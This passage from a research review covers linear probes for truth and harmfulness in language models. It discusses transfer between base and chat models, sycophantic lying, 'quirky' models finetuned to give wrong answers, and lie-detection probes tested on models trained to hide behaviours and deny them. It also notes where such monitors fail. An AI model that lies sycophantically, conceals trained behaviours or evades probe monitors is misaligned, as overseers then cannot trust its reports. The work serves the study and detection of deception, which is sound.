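Tsatsos's experiments support this distinction between recognising harm and refusing. He trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that contain similar alarming words. He then applied the probes, without retraining, to each model's chat version and to a reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second. Knowledge of which requests are harmful thus seems to survive chat training, although the direction that controls refusal often has to come from the chat model.

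Simple geometry explains why rotations of up to 35 degrees did so little damage. Suppose the probe's scores for each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and let d be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the classes are round clouds and their separation rotates by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the distance d. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.95 only to about 0.92. In the reasoning models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angles alone predicted. This is possible if the activations moved partly in directions that the probe ignores.

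A probe's threshold may transfer less well than its ranking of examples. In the base models, the probes at their default threshold wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of requests that only sounded harmful, compared with 38% to 68% in the reasoning models. A developer who reuses a probe's weights might therefore still have to reset its threshold. The truth-probing accuracies in Llama and Mistral show no sign of this problem.

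Transferring a probe between unrelated models is much harder. Alpman's translated truth probes reached a typical AUROC of 0.82 on TruthfulQA, which was 86% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own difference-of-means probe. Some performance was therefore lost even after translation. The result isn't directly comparable with those of Du and colleagues, because TruthfulQA is harder than simple statements about cities.

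### Refused knowledge and attention heads

Probes can also transfer when the chat model refuses to give the information they predict. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes on base Gemma-2 and Yi models to predict the models' numerical answers to controversial questions, such as the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They applied the probes to the chat versions and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave to a prompt designed to get around their refusals. For many questions about countries and occupations, the base probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat model. They often did worse for political figures and invented names, but probes trained on the chat model were often poor there too. All these probes predict what a model would answer, whether or not it is correct, so the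 results are evidence that probes for stored associations transfer, more than that probes for truth do.

Chat models may also inherit the components that produce a truth signal. Each attention module has several attention heads that work in parallel. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on each head's output to tell whether an answer agreed with a text or image in the prompt. They scored each head by its probe's accuracy, then checked whether the same heads scored well in related models.

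Their main examples were Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, and Qwen2.5-7B, along with versions of both that also accept images. Within each family, the heads' scores correlated at about 0.77 to 0.98 when the researchers used comparable data for each model. The correlation between Vicuna and its image-reading descendants was still 0.51 to 0.64 when the datasets differed. The correlation between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.08. The attention weights differed by an average of about 0.03 within the Vicuna family, compared with 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

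Choi and colleagues also used Vicuna's head scores to improve LLaVA-1.5, a descendant of Vicuna that reads images. When they amplified the heads that had scored well in Vicuna, the share of objects in LLaVA's descriptions that weren't in the image fell from 7.0% to 5.4%. Using LLaVA's own scores reduced it to 6.2%. A text-only result is less convincing, because although using Llama 2's scores raised Vicuna's accuracy at judging answers from 38.9% to 48.5%, guessing would give about 50%. Vicuna may just have started accepting answers more often.

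This work differs from probe transfer in that it transfers a ranking of heads instead of probe weights, and it measures whether an answer fits the supplied context, not whether it agrees with facts the model has learned. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B more closely by measuring how much individual heads affect their answers. The ten strongest heads for retrieving an answer had almost identical average effects in the two versions (0.118 and 0.117). Chat training mainly amplified the components that carry an opinion stated in the prompt.

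### How far the result reaches

The evidence for truth probes comes from short, unambiguous statements, and even among these, accuracy was lower on the more varied scientific facts. None of the six sets contained negated statements, so the results may miss an important change. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes on affirmative city statements and tested them on negated ones within the same model. In the base version of OLMo 2 7B, the probe tended to reverse true and false, with a score equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.18. After supervised finetuning, a new probe trained the same way reached about 0.69. Good transfer on affirmative statements therefore doesn't guarantee that the probe's direction has the same meaning in both models.

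How well a probe transfers also depends on which token it reads. Laubrock moved probes between the base and chat versions of six models that were judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. The probes lost very little at the tokens of the text itself, but at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss grew in later layers. In the upper third of the network, probes for truth and for fake hotel reviews typically lost 0.5 to 1.1 units of d, the separation measure in the formula above. For example, a drop in d from 2 to 1.2 would lower the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.80. Du and colleagues read the end of the statement at a fairly early layer, so transfer may have been relatively easy there.

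Their prompts also made the base and chat models do nearly the same thing. Both read plain statements, and in the intervention both followed four examples. A deployed chat model instead receives a conversation with special markers between the turns. Tsatsos left these markers out as well, so his results don't show whether a probe trained on the base model works in this chat format.

The truth results are also limited to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Tsatsos's work suggests that transfer can succeed at 32 billion, though only for harmful requests. Some researchers already rely on transfer for truth probes in larger models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes truth probes fitted to Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, with held-out AUROCs of 0.947 and 0.966. The probes were then applied without retraining to finetuned versions to measure changes in the models' beliefs.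 If a statement's score changes after finetuning, the model may have changed its assessment of the statement, or the truth direction may have moved. Retraining the probe on the finetuned model, using statements whose truth isn't in dispute, would help distinguish these explanations.

A bigger gap is that the models in all these truth experiments read statements someone else had written. A monitor for a chat model would have to judge the model's own replies, and the model may find its own errors plausible. The monitor would also have to catch cases where the model agrees with a user's mistake. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that chat training weakens the link between this kind of falsehood and others.

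## What does chat training change about how truth is represented?

Base-model probes transfer to chat models on short factual claims, but probes work much less well when a chat model gives a false answer because a user suggested it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., February 2026) compares these two kinds of falsehood in five pairs of base and chat models: Llama with about 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion.

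### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five types: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. For the first four, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made them false by adding "not", changing a quantity or swapping in wrong information. They removed ambiguous statements by hand, which left about 600 true and 600 false ones of each type. The models read them as an assistant's reply to a request for a fact. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset of short descriptions of actions, each followed by a reply that the action was or wasn't wrong.

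To study sycophantic lying, they first asked each model multiple-choice science and maths questions from MMLU, then asked again with a short biography of an expert user who stated a preferred answer. For example, a model might first answer A, then switch to D when a physics professor says the answer is D. In the matching control, the same professor says A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can distinguish them only by detecting whether the answer differs from the one the model gave on its own.

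It is debatable whether this is lying, because an expert's opinion is evidence and the model's belief may have changed in response. The researchers kept only questions on which the model had been fairly confident, and got similar results when they instead kept those it had first answered correctly. These restrictions make a reasonable change of belief less likely but don't rule it out. The behaviour was also fairly rare, at 8.5% in the 70B chat model.

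In the second kind, expectation-inverted lying, a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person is followed by one of Azaria and Mitchell's true or false statements. Since the user expects falsehoods, a true statement counts as the lie. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would therefore have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, and one that tracked whether the model was doing as asked would have an AUROC of 1.

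In the 70B chat model, every probe scored above 0.95 on the type of example it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five ordinary types worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, sycophantic and expectation-inverted. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed. The failure on expectation-inverted lying reflects the labels as much as the model. The failure on sycophancy is more worrying, because a sycophantic answer to a question the model first got right is also false in the ordinary sense.

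### Sycophantic answers in base and chat models

Chat training is partly responsible for the failure of probes to transfer between ordinary statements and sycophancy. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary types of statement other than ethics and tested them on sycophancy, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 8B and Llama 70B. In the chat versions, it was 0.59 for 8B and 0.62 for 70B. The 3B model showed the same pattern, and so did probes trained on sycophancy and tested on ordinary statements.

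The formula AUROC = Φ(d/√2) from the previous section converts AUROC into the distance between the average scores of honest and sycophantic answers. This distance is 0.91 standard deviations in the base models (AUROC 0.74), and 0.43 and 0.32 in the chat models (AUROC 0.62 and 0.59). Suppose that a probe trained on sycophancy itself reaches an AUROC of 0.95, or 2.33 standard deviations, and that the two groups of answers form round clouds. The ordinary truth direction would then be about 67 degrees from the sycophancy direction in the base models, and 79 to 82 degrees from it in the chat models. The two directions would thus have been far apart before chat training, which would have moved them more than half of the remaining way to a right angle.

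The evidence is weaker for Qwen. In both Qwen pairs, the drop appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more heavily. A very strong penalty pushes logistic regression towards the difference-of-means direction, so in these models the change may depend on which of several workable directions the probe finds. It is also unclear whether the base and chat models were tested on the same answers, because the researchers collected sycophantic answers from the models themselves, and a base model may give sycophantic answers to different questions from its chat version.

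### Why ordinary cosine similarity is misleading

If two probes work on each other's data, one might expect their weights to point in similar directions. Yet the ordinary cosine similarity between most of the probes was close to zero, even for definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was nearly perfect (0.99). Ying and colleagues replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

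where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 0.01. One probe has weights (1, 10) and the other (1, −10). The second coordinate varies so little that the first determines almost the whole score of both probes. Their ordinary cosine similarity is nonetheless (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, which would normally indicate near opposites. The Mahalanobis version, which weights each coordinate by its variance, is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. Something similar happens in Llama 70B, whose activations have 8,192 coordinates but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Along the other directions, a probe's weights can be almost arbitrary without affecting its predictions.

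Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, Mahalanobis similarity accounted for at least 95% of the variation, and cosine similarity for 1% to 55%.

The researchers leave the theory behind this relationship to future work, but part of it follows from the formula. If probe B is the best least-squares probe for the test data, the similarity equals

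(correlation of A's scores with the labels) / (correlation of B's scores with the labels)

The denominator is high whenever B works well, so the similarity mostly measures how well A's scores match the labels, which is close to what AUROC measures. This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. It also limits the measure's use for predicting transfer to a new kind of lie, because training probe B requires labelled examples of that lie, and those examples could be used to test probe A directly. The measure is more useful for showing that low ordinary cosine similarity between two probes is poor evidence that a model represents two kinds of truth separately.

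### Why a probe trained on everything still works

A single linear probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has general truth directions that the narrower probes missed. Training on varied data may cancel out features that are useful in only one dataset, as it may have with the 41 datasets that Liu, Chen and colleagues combined.

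The joint probe could also succeed by combining several specific features without detecting a general one, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. Suppose that true and false facts lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), while honest and sycophantic answers lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two datasets vary along perpendicular directions, but the score x + y is positive for true facts and honest answers and negative for false facts and sycophantic answers. Since the joint probe was trained on examples of sycophancy, its success also doesn't show that it would catch a kind of lie missing from its training data.

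To separate general from specific directions, they repeatedly trained a probe on all the data and removed its direction from the activations before training the next. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and up to 100% accurate on other datasets. After removing several shared directions, they still found directions that worked on one dataset and performed near chance on the rest. In another experiment, they erased all the linearly readable information about one type of truth. Probes for the other types still worked on their own data, but transferred to only some of the other types. So the model has directions that some types share and others lack, which means it has more than a single truth direction or a set of unrelated ones.

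They also tested in Llama 8B whether these directions affect the model's answers. For 1,024 factual questions, they measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Shifting the activations along the specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while shifting them along a general direction lowered it by 0.07. Neither effect is large, since the ratio itself changed by only about 5% and 7%. Shifting along the sycophancy direction lowered the ratio even more than the general one. The researchers note that the questions tested factual knowledge and that the general direction also reflects variation related to sycophancy, which may explain why it lowered the ratio.

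### How this fits with probes that transfer from base to chat

Du and colleagues' transfer result compares the same kind of statement across two models, while the sycophancy result compares two kinds of falsehood within one model. Both results would hold if chat training left the ordinary truth direction in place but moved the activations for sycophantic answers away from it.

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, but with different statements, layers and ways of combining tokens. Ying and colleagues tested both kinds of falsehood on the same checkpoints, but report only probes trained and tested on the same model.

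Applying the base model's probes to the chat model would fill the gap. If the sycophancy probe failed on the chat model while the probe for plain facts still worked, chat training must have moved the sycophancy direction. If both probes still worked, the directions would have changed little, and the weaker link would need another explanation, such as differences between the two models' answers.

### Could the changed geometry cause sycophancy?

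Ying and colleagues suggest that the greater separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, as earlier studies had found. Perhaps chat models are less likely to give answers they represent as false, but that tendency wouldn't stop them from giving in to a user if they no longer represent doing so along the ordinary truth direction.

The evidence so far is only a correlation. Rewarding agreeable replies could make a model more sycophantic and separately change how it represents those replies. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that chat training in Llama-3.1-8B mainly amplified the components that carry the user's opinion, which suggests a different cause. The steering experiment doesn't resolve the question, because it measured answers to factual questions without user pressure.

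A causal test would have to change the geometry and measure how often the model then agrees with wrong suggestions. For example, researchers could shift a chat model's activations while it processes a user's wrong suggestion, so that the suggestion is again represented as false along the ordinary truth direction. If this shift reduced sycophancy and a random shift of the same size didn't, the geometry would probably be part of the cause. Researchers would also need to check that the model still accepted correct suggestions, because a shift that made it disregard all suggestions would also reduce measured sycophancy.

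Training experiments could test the explanation more directly. Researchers could give two copies of a base model the same chat training, but penalize one of them when the two directions diverge. If the explanation is right, the penalized copy should be less sycophantic. Studying checkpoints from the middle of chat training would be easier. This couldn't prove the explanation, but it could count against it if sycophancy rose well before the directions diverged.

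### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

Most truth probes can only label a statement true or false, but a model may have no information about the statement. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third class, "neither", and tests it on seven base and nine chat models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families.

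Their statements cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and half of the statements are negated. For the third class, they generated names that follow the letter patterns of real ones, then used databases and web searches to remove any that exist. A model therefore can't have learned whether a statement such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is true.

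They also questioned the habit of reading only the last token, and designed a probe called sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning) that uses every token in the statement. To train its detector for true statements, the method

1. treats each statement as a bag of token activations, and assumes that a true statement contains at least one token with a "true" signal while other statements contain none;
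2. fits a linear classifier to these bags and uses it to score every token in the true statements;
3. labels a token as positive only if it has one of the highest scores and belongs to the part that settles the matter, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia";
4. trains an ordinary linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.

The method trains two more detectors, for "false" and "neither", in the same way, then converts the three scores into probabilities. It uses a separate set of labelled statements to work out which answers it can rule out while keeping the right one at least 90% of the time. The probe abstains unless exactly one answer remains.

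The table averages the per-model results for the six base models that have an exact chat counterpart in the study. Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), where 0 means random predictions and 1 means perfect ones. "Asking" means giving the model a multiple-choice question about the statement. The difference-of-means probe was trained only on true and false statements, and outputs "neither" when it can't assign a statement to one of those two classes.

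| Statements | Asking, base | Asking, chat | Difference of means, base | Difference of means, chat | sAwMIL, base | sAwMIL, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Medicines | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Words | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Chat training improved the models' answers on all three topics but hardly changed how well the probes worked. Part of the improvement probably came from better instruction-following, since the base models had to answer a multiple-choice question without any examples. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.00 when asked about cities, while the sAwMIL probe scored 0.99 on its activations. As with T5 and UnifiedQA, further training mainly helped the models express what a probe could already detect.

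The comparison between the probes is less fair, because sAwMIL's scores exclude the statements on which it abstains and because, unlike the difference-of-means probe, it had examples of the third class to learn from. With the abstentions included, sAwMIL's averages over all 16 models are 0.96 for cities, 0.79 for medicines and 0.87 for words. A probe that sorted every true and false city statement correctly but split the "neither" statements evenly between true and false would have an MCC of about 0.66, which is what the difference-of-means probe scored in the base models. Its low score on cities may therefore reflect only the missing third class. The same calculation gives 0.77 for medicines and 0.51 for words, so the difference-of-means probe must also have made other errors on those two datasets.

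### Where probes do worse than asking the model

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that common probes sometimes do worse than asking the model. With the last token, the difference of means did worse in only one of 48 combinations of model and topic. This was the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B on cities, where the probe scored 0.73 and the model's own answers scored 0.82. That model also answered best when asked, which fits the earlier evidence that a probe adds less once a model answers well.

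It was much more common when the researchers applied the probe to every token and kept the highest score. On cities, the difference of means then fell to 0.00 in six of the nine chat models, although those models scored 0.47 to 0.82 when asked. The probe had learned only from last tokens, so its scores for words like "the" were meaningless, and one high score was enough to decide the result. This matters for monitoring longer texts, where no one marks the end of each claim. The result doesn't mean the last token lacks information about truth.

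Probes also transferred between topics better in chat models. When sAwMIL was trained on one topic and tested on another, its average MCC was 0.77 in the chat models and 0.68 in the base models. Gemma 7B showed the opposite pattern, and the two groups don't match exactly because the chat models include two specialised in medicine. Together with the sycophancy results, this suggests that chat training doesn't simply weaken the general representation of truth. It may bring ordinary facts about different topics closer together while moving sycophantic answers further from them.

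The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take this as evidence that truth and falsehood don't lie on a single axis, but adding a third class, "neither", could produce the same result by itself. If the three groups lay at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the directions separating each group from the other two would have cosine similarities of −0.5 with one another, even though a straight line would still run from "false" to "true". The result is better evidence that "neither" is not just a midpoint between the two.

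### How stable is the boundary around truth?

The third class might only reflect unfamiliar names, since all its examples were about invented things. Working with Dies and Maynard, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad addressed this by adding statements from well-known fiction, which are about familiar things that don't exist (for example, "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"). The first version of their paper, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), covered 16 models. A July 2026 revision, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, covers 21 base and chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

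Dies and colleagues retrained sAwMIL with some of the invented or fictional statements relabelled as true. They then counted how many real true statements the new probe rejected, considering only those the original probe had classified correctly. The typical share was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words, and it was under 10% in nearly every individual model.

The models' own answers were much less stable. When the researchers put 100 statements containing invented names before a question about a real city, the typical model rejected just over half of the true statements it had previously accepted. When the added statements came from familiar fiction instead, the share was 17% to 27%.

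These results do not show that the models' internal representation of truth stayed the same while their answers changed. Relabelling changes the probe but not the activations, whereas a new prompt changes the activations themselves. A linear probe with thousands of coordinates can often fit some new labels while still fitting the old ones. A better test would be to apply the original probe to the activations after the 100 invented statements, which would show whether the representation of truth changes along with the answers.

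## Can a probe find the right answer in a model finetuned to give the wrong one?

When a chat model agrees with a user's mistake, researchers can't be sure that it still represents the right answer. Mallen and Belrose (2023) avoided this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by finetuning base models to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appears. Such a "quirky" model still answers correctly for Alice, so it can't have lost the knowledge that it fails to use for Bob.

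### Alice, Bob and the questions they disagree on

The experiment covers 12 tasks, each with two possible answers. Five involve arithmetic, and the others cover geography, book authorship, science, sentiment and whether one text follows from another. Mallen and Belrose finetuned eight decoders from the Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral families on each task separately, which gave 96 models.

Suppose that in an addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum. The prompt gives a name and an equation, and the model has to answer "True" or "False".

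| Equation | Correct answer, given for Alice | Answer given for Bob | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 + 25 = 39 | True | False | Yes |
| 14 + 25 = 49 | False | True | Yes |
| 14 + 25 = 58 | False | False | No |

The researchers train the probe only on Alice's prompts, where the model's output is also the correct answer. A probe could succeed in training by detecting either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. Bob's prompts distinguish the two. On the first two equations, a probe that detects truth still scores 39 above 49, while a probe that detects the output scores 49 above 39. Over many such pairs, the first probe has an AUROC of 1 and the second an AUROC of 0.

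The third equation can't distinguish the two probes, because both would classify it as false. If Alice and Bob agreed on 60% of the questions, a probe that tracked only the model's output would be right on that 60% of Bob's prompts and wrong on the other 40%, so it might seem to partly detect truth. The test therefore counts only the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC near 0.5 is harder to interpret, since the probe may have detected neither truth nor output, or a mixture of both.

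The probes are also trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. This imitates the intended use, in which people can label only the questions they can check.

### The middle layers work best

Mallen and Belrose compared seven linear methods. Three read single activations: logistic regression, difference of means, and Fisher's linear discriminant. The other four use contrast pairs: logistic regression, difference of means, CCS, and PCA on the differences within pairs. Logistic regression on contrast pairs performed best. Their measure of success, like Garg's formula, uses the model's own AUROC for Bob as the floor and its AUROC for Alice as the ceiling.

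The probe closed 89% of the gap between the AUROC of the model's own answers for Alice and for Bob, or 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. For example, if the model's AUROC was 0.95 for Alice and 0.15 for Bob, closing 75% of the gap would mean a probe AUROC of 0.75.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, whatever the model output. This fits the role of the later layers, which have to prepare Bob's answer before the model can give it.

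Mallen and Belrose took the earliest layer at which the probe's advantage over chance on Alice's prompts reached 95% of its maximum. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.98, for instance, they would take the first layer with at least 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.48, or about 0.96. Choosing the best layer by its score on Bob's prompts would require the labels the method is supposed to work without.

The choice of method matters less with this rule. A team at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried to improve on CCS by also requiring a probe to score paraphrases of a statement similarly, and by adding some labels. Nearly every version worked well at the earliest informative layer. Averaged over all layers, the best versions had an AUROC of 0.648, hardly better than the plain difference of means, at 0.630. Requiring opposite answers to get opposite scores, the central idea of CCS, made the results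 worse.

### The same test on a recurrent model

All the models so far have been transformers. Mamba is a recurrent model that carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next instead of using attention, so everything it retains from earlier text has to fit in that state. Its layers still add their outputs to a residual stream, so the usual probes work without modification.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeats the quirky experiment on Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of nearly the same size pretrained on the same corpus, SlimPajama. The similar size and shared pretraining data make this a much cleaner test of architecture than the 2022 comparison of six models. The experiment uses 11 of the 12 tasks, leaving out the population questions because all the easy examples had the same label. The table gives the average AUROC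 on Bob's hard questions.

| Method | Training prompts | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Alice, easy | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | Alice, easy | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Fisher's linear discriminant | Alice, easy | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 0.71 | 0.68 |
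| CCS | Alice and Bob | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice and Bob | 0.69 | 0.66 |

(The paper's summary table gives 0.52 for BTLM with logistic regression on contrast pairs, but the results for the individual tasks average 0.71.)

Mamba scores slightly higher with every method trained on Alice's prompts. With the difference of means, most of its lead comes from SciQ, a set of science questions, where it scores 0.91 against 0.67. Without SciQ, the averages are 0.77 and 0.76. These results suggest that a truth signal doesn't depend on attention, though a single pair of models can't show that recurrent models are better suited to probing.

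CCS did about as well as some of the labelled probes when trained only on Alice's prompts, but failed when trained on a mixture. In Mamba, its AUROC on sentiment fell from 0.98 to 0.51, possibly because a mixture gives CCS more features to detect, including the name. Farquhar and colleagues showed that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over such features, and a probe that detected only the name would score 0.5 here. PCA's score fell very little, so the right answer was still fairly prominent in the activations.

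Probe results varied far more between tasks than between the two architectures. On modular addition and squaring, every probe was close to chance in both models. The models themselves reached an AUROC of only 0.59 on modular addition for Alice, so there was little knowledge to find. They reached about 0.77 on squaring, so the probes missed something the models could use.

It is also unclear how well the finetuning worked. Paulo and colleagues score the models' own answers to Bob's hard questions, and Mamba's scores range from 0.21 on authors to 0.91 on capitals. They don't say whether the scores measure agreement with the correct answers or with Bob's. If they measure agreement with the correct answers, Mamba still mostly answered correctly about capitals, and if they measure agreement with Bob's, it mostly didn't give his wrong answers about authors. Either way, the finetuning can't have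 worked equally well on all tasks.

The main result seems to hold despite this problem. The difference-of-means probe averaged 0.74 in Mamba and 0.72 in BTLM on authors, addition and subtraction, where the models' scores were lowest. It averaged 0.90 and 0.85 on capitals, science, sentiment and inference, where the models' scores were highest. The probe beat chance on both groups, so it did so on whichever one contains the false answers.

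A comparison with a classifier that uses only the words of a review would also have been useful. Swapping "Alice" for "Bob" leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so such a classifier might transfer between the two just as well as a probe. The design rules out a probe that relies on the model's output, but the probe could still be using cues in the text.

Both studies also tried to detect that something was wrong without working out the right answer. They combined the probe's outputs from all layers into one vector x, and recorded the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions. A new prompt counts as suspicious if its vector lies far from that mean:

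d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

In the original study, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Across the probing methods, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM, so the transformer did better here. But the detector only measures how unusual a prompt is, so an unfamiliar name could also cause it to flag a truthful answer.

### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

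Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which replace the single MLP in a standard ("dense") transformer layer with many MLPs, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They still have a residual stream, so there is no obvious reason for linear probes to fail.

Cooney's tests on prompted lies included many mixture-of-experts models. The paper doesn't compare architectures, but four of these models have a dense counterpart of similar total size from the same developer and generation. In the table, "Apollo" is a probe trained on true statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive. "Did you lie?" is a probe that uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question. The scores are balanced accuracies. Each is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

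| Dense model / mixture of experts | Apollo, dense | Apollo, mixture | "Did you lie?", dense | "Did you lie?", mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B / Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.6-27B / Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B / Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

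Neither architecture has a consistent advantage, although the mixture-of-experts models use only about 3 to 4 billion parameters per token (the number after the "A" in their names). Differences within a pair reach 0.12, so a small effect could easily go undetected with only four pairs.

Diffusion language models depart further from the standard design. They start with a reply of masked tokens and fill it in over several steps, so their training resembles that of an encoder. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) probed six diffusion models, two of which are also mixtures of experts. All six write code, and the probes predicted whether a program would pass its tests, which is a different kind of correctness from the truth of a factual statement.

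The researchers compared passing and failing attempts at the same problem, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising hard problems. At the best layer, the probe's AUROC ranged from about 0.68 in Stable-DiffCoder to 0.82 in LLaDA-flash. They also made small edits to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", to check that the probe wasn't just recognising bad style. On the edited programs, DiffuCoder's probe scored 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks.

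The same kind of probe scored 0.56 to 0.70 on three next-token models, but two of these were tested on different programming tasks, and Miglani and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effects of architecture and training. Developers also often build diffusion models from existing next-token models, so the two types may share representations. The probes also didn't clearly add anything beyond the models' own confidence. In DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and a measure of the model's certainty about its tokens scored 0.838, on only 19 problems.

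Little published work compares truth probes on standard transformers with those on hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers. Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem in interpretability.

### Is the quirk too easy to see through?

A quirky model may be unusually easy to probe. To produce Bob's errors, it could compute the right answer as before and apply Bob's rule in its last layers. Training even rewards it for keeping the right answer, which it needs for Alice. Paulo and colleagues also finetuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. If a model's false answers came from long and varied training, the right answer might be harder to find. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, raise this concern about artificially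 dishonest models in general, whose implanted behaviour may be narrowly localised and therefore easy to detect.

One reply is that a model that deceives people strategically also needs to represent the truth, if only to hide it, so keeping the right answer for Alice is realistic in that respect. But if training rewarded wrong answers in every context, the model would no longer need the right ones and might come to represent the wrong ones as true. A probe that classified them as true would then accurately measure the model's belief but be useless to someone who wanted to know the facts.

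This ambiguity affects synthetic document finetuning, a newer way of instilling falsehoods that trains a model on many generated documents from a fictional world where a false claim holds. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) warns that researchers can't assume the model believes the claim afterwards and have to check, using much the same methods as for any other belief. Quirky models largely avoid this difficulty because researchers can judge the models' knowledge from their answers for Alice.

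Cooney ran a harder test by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to have hidden behaviours and deny them. One version assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. It states this belief in its written reasoning, which is evidence that the denial is a lie. Cooney trained new probes on each finetuned model, so if a probe fails, the reason can't be that finetuning rotated the truth direction.

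| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, finetuned models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, finetuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

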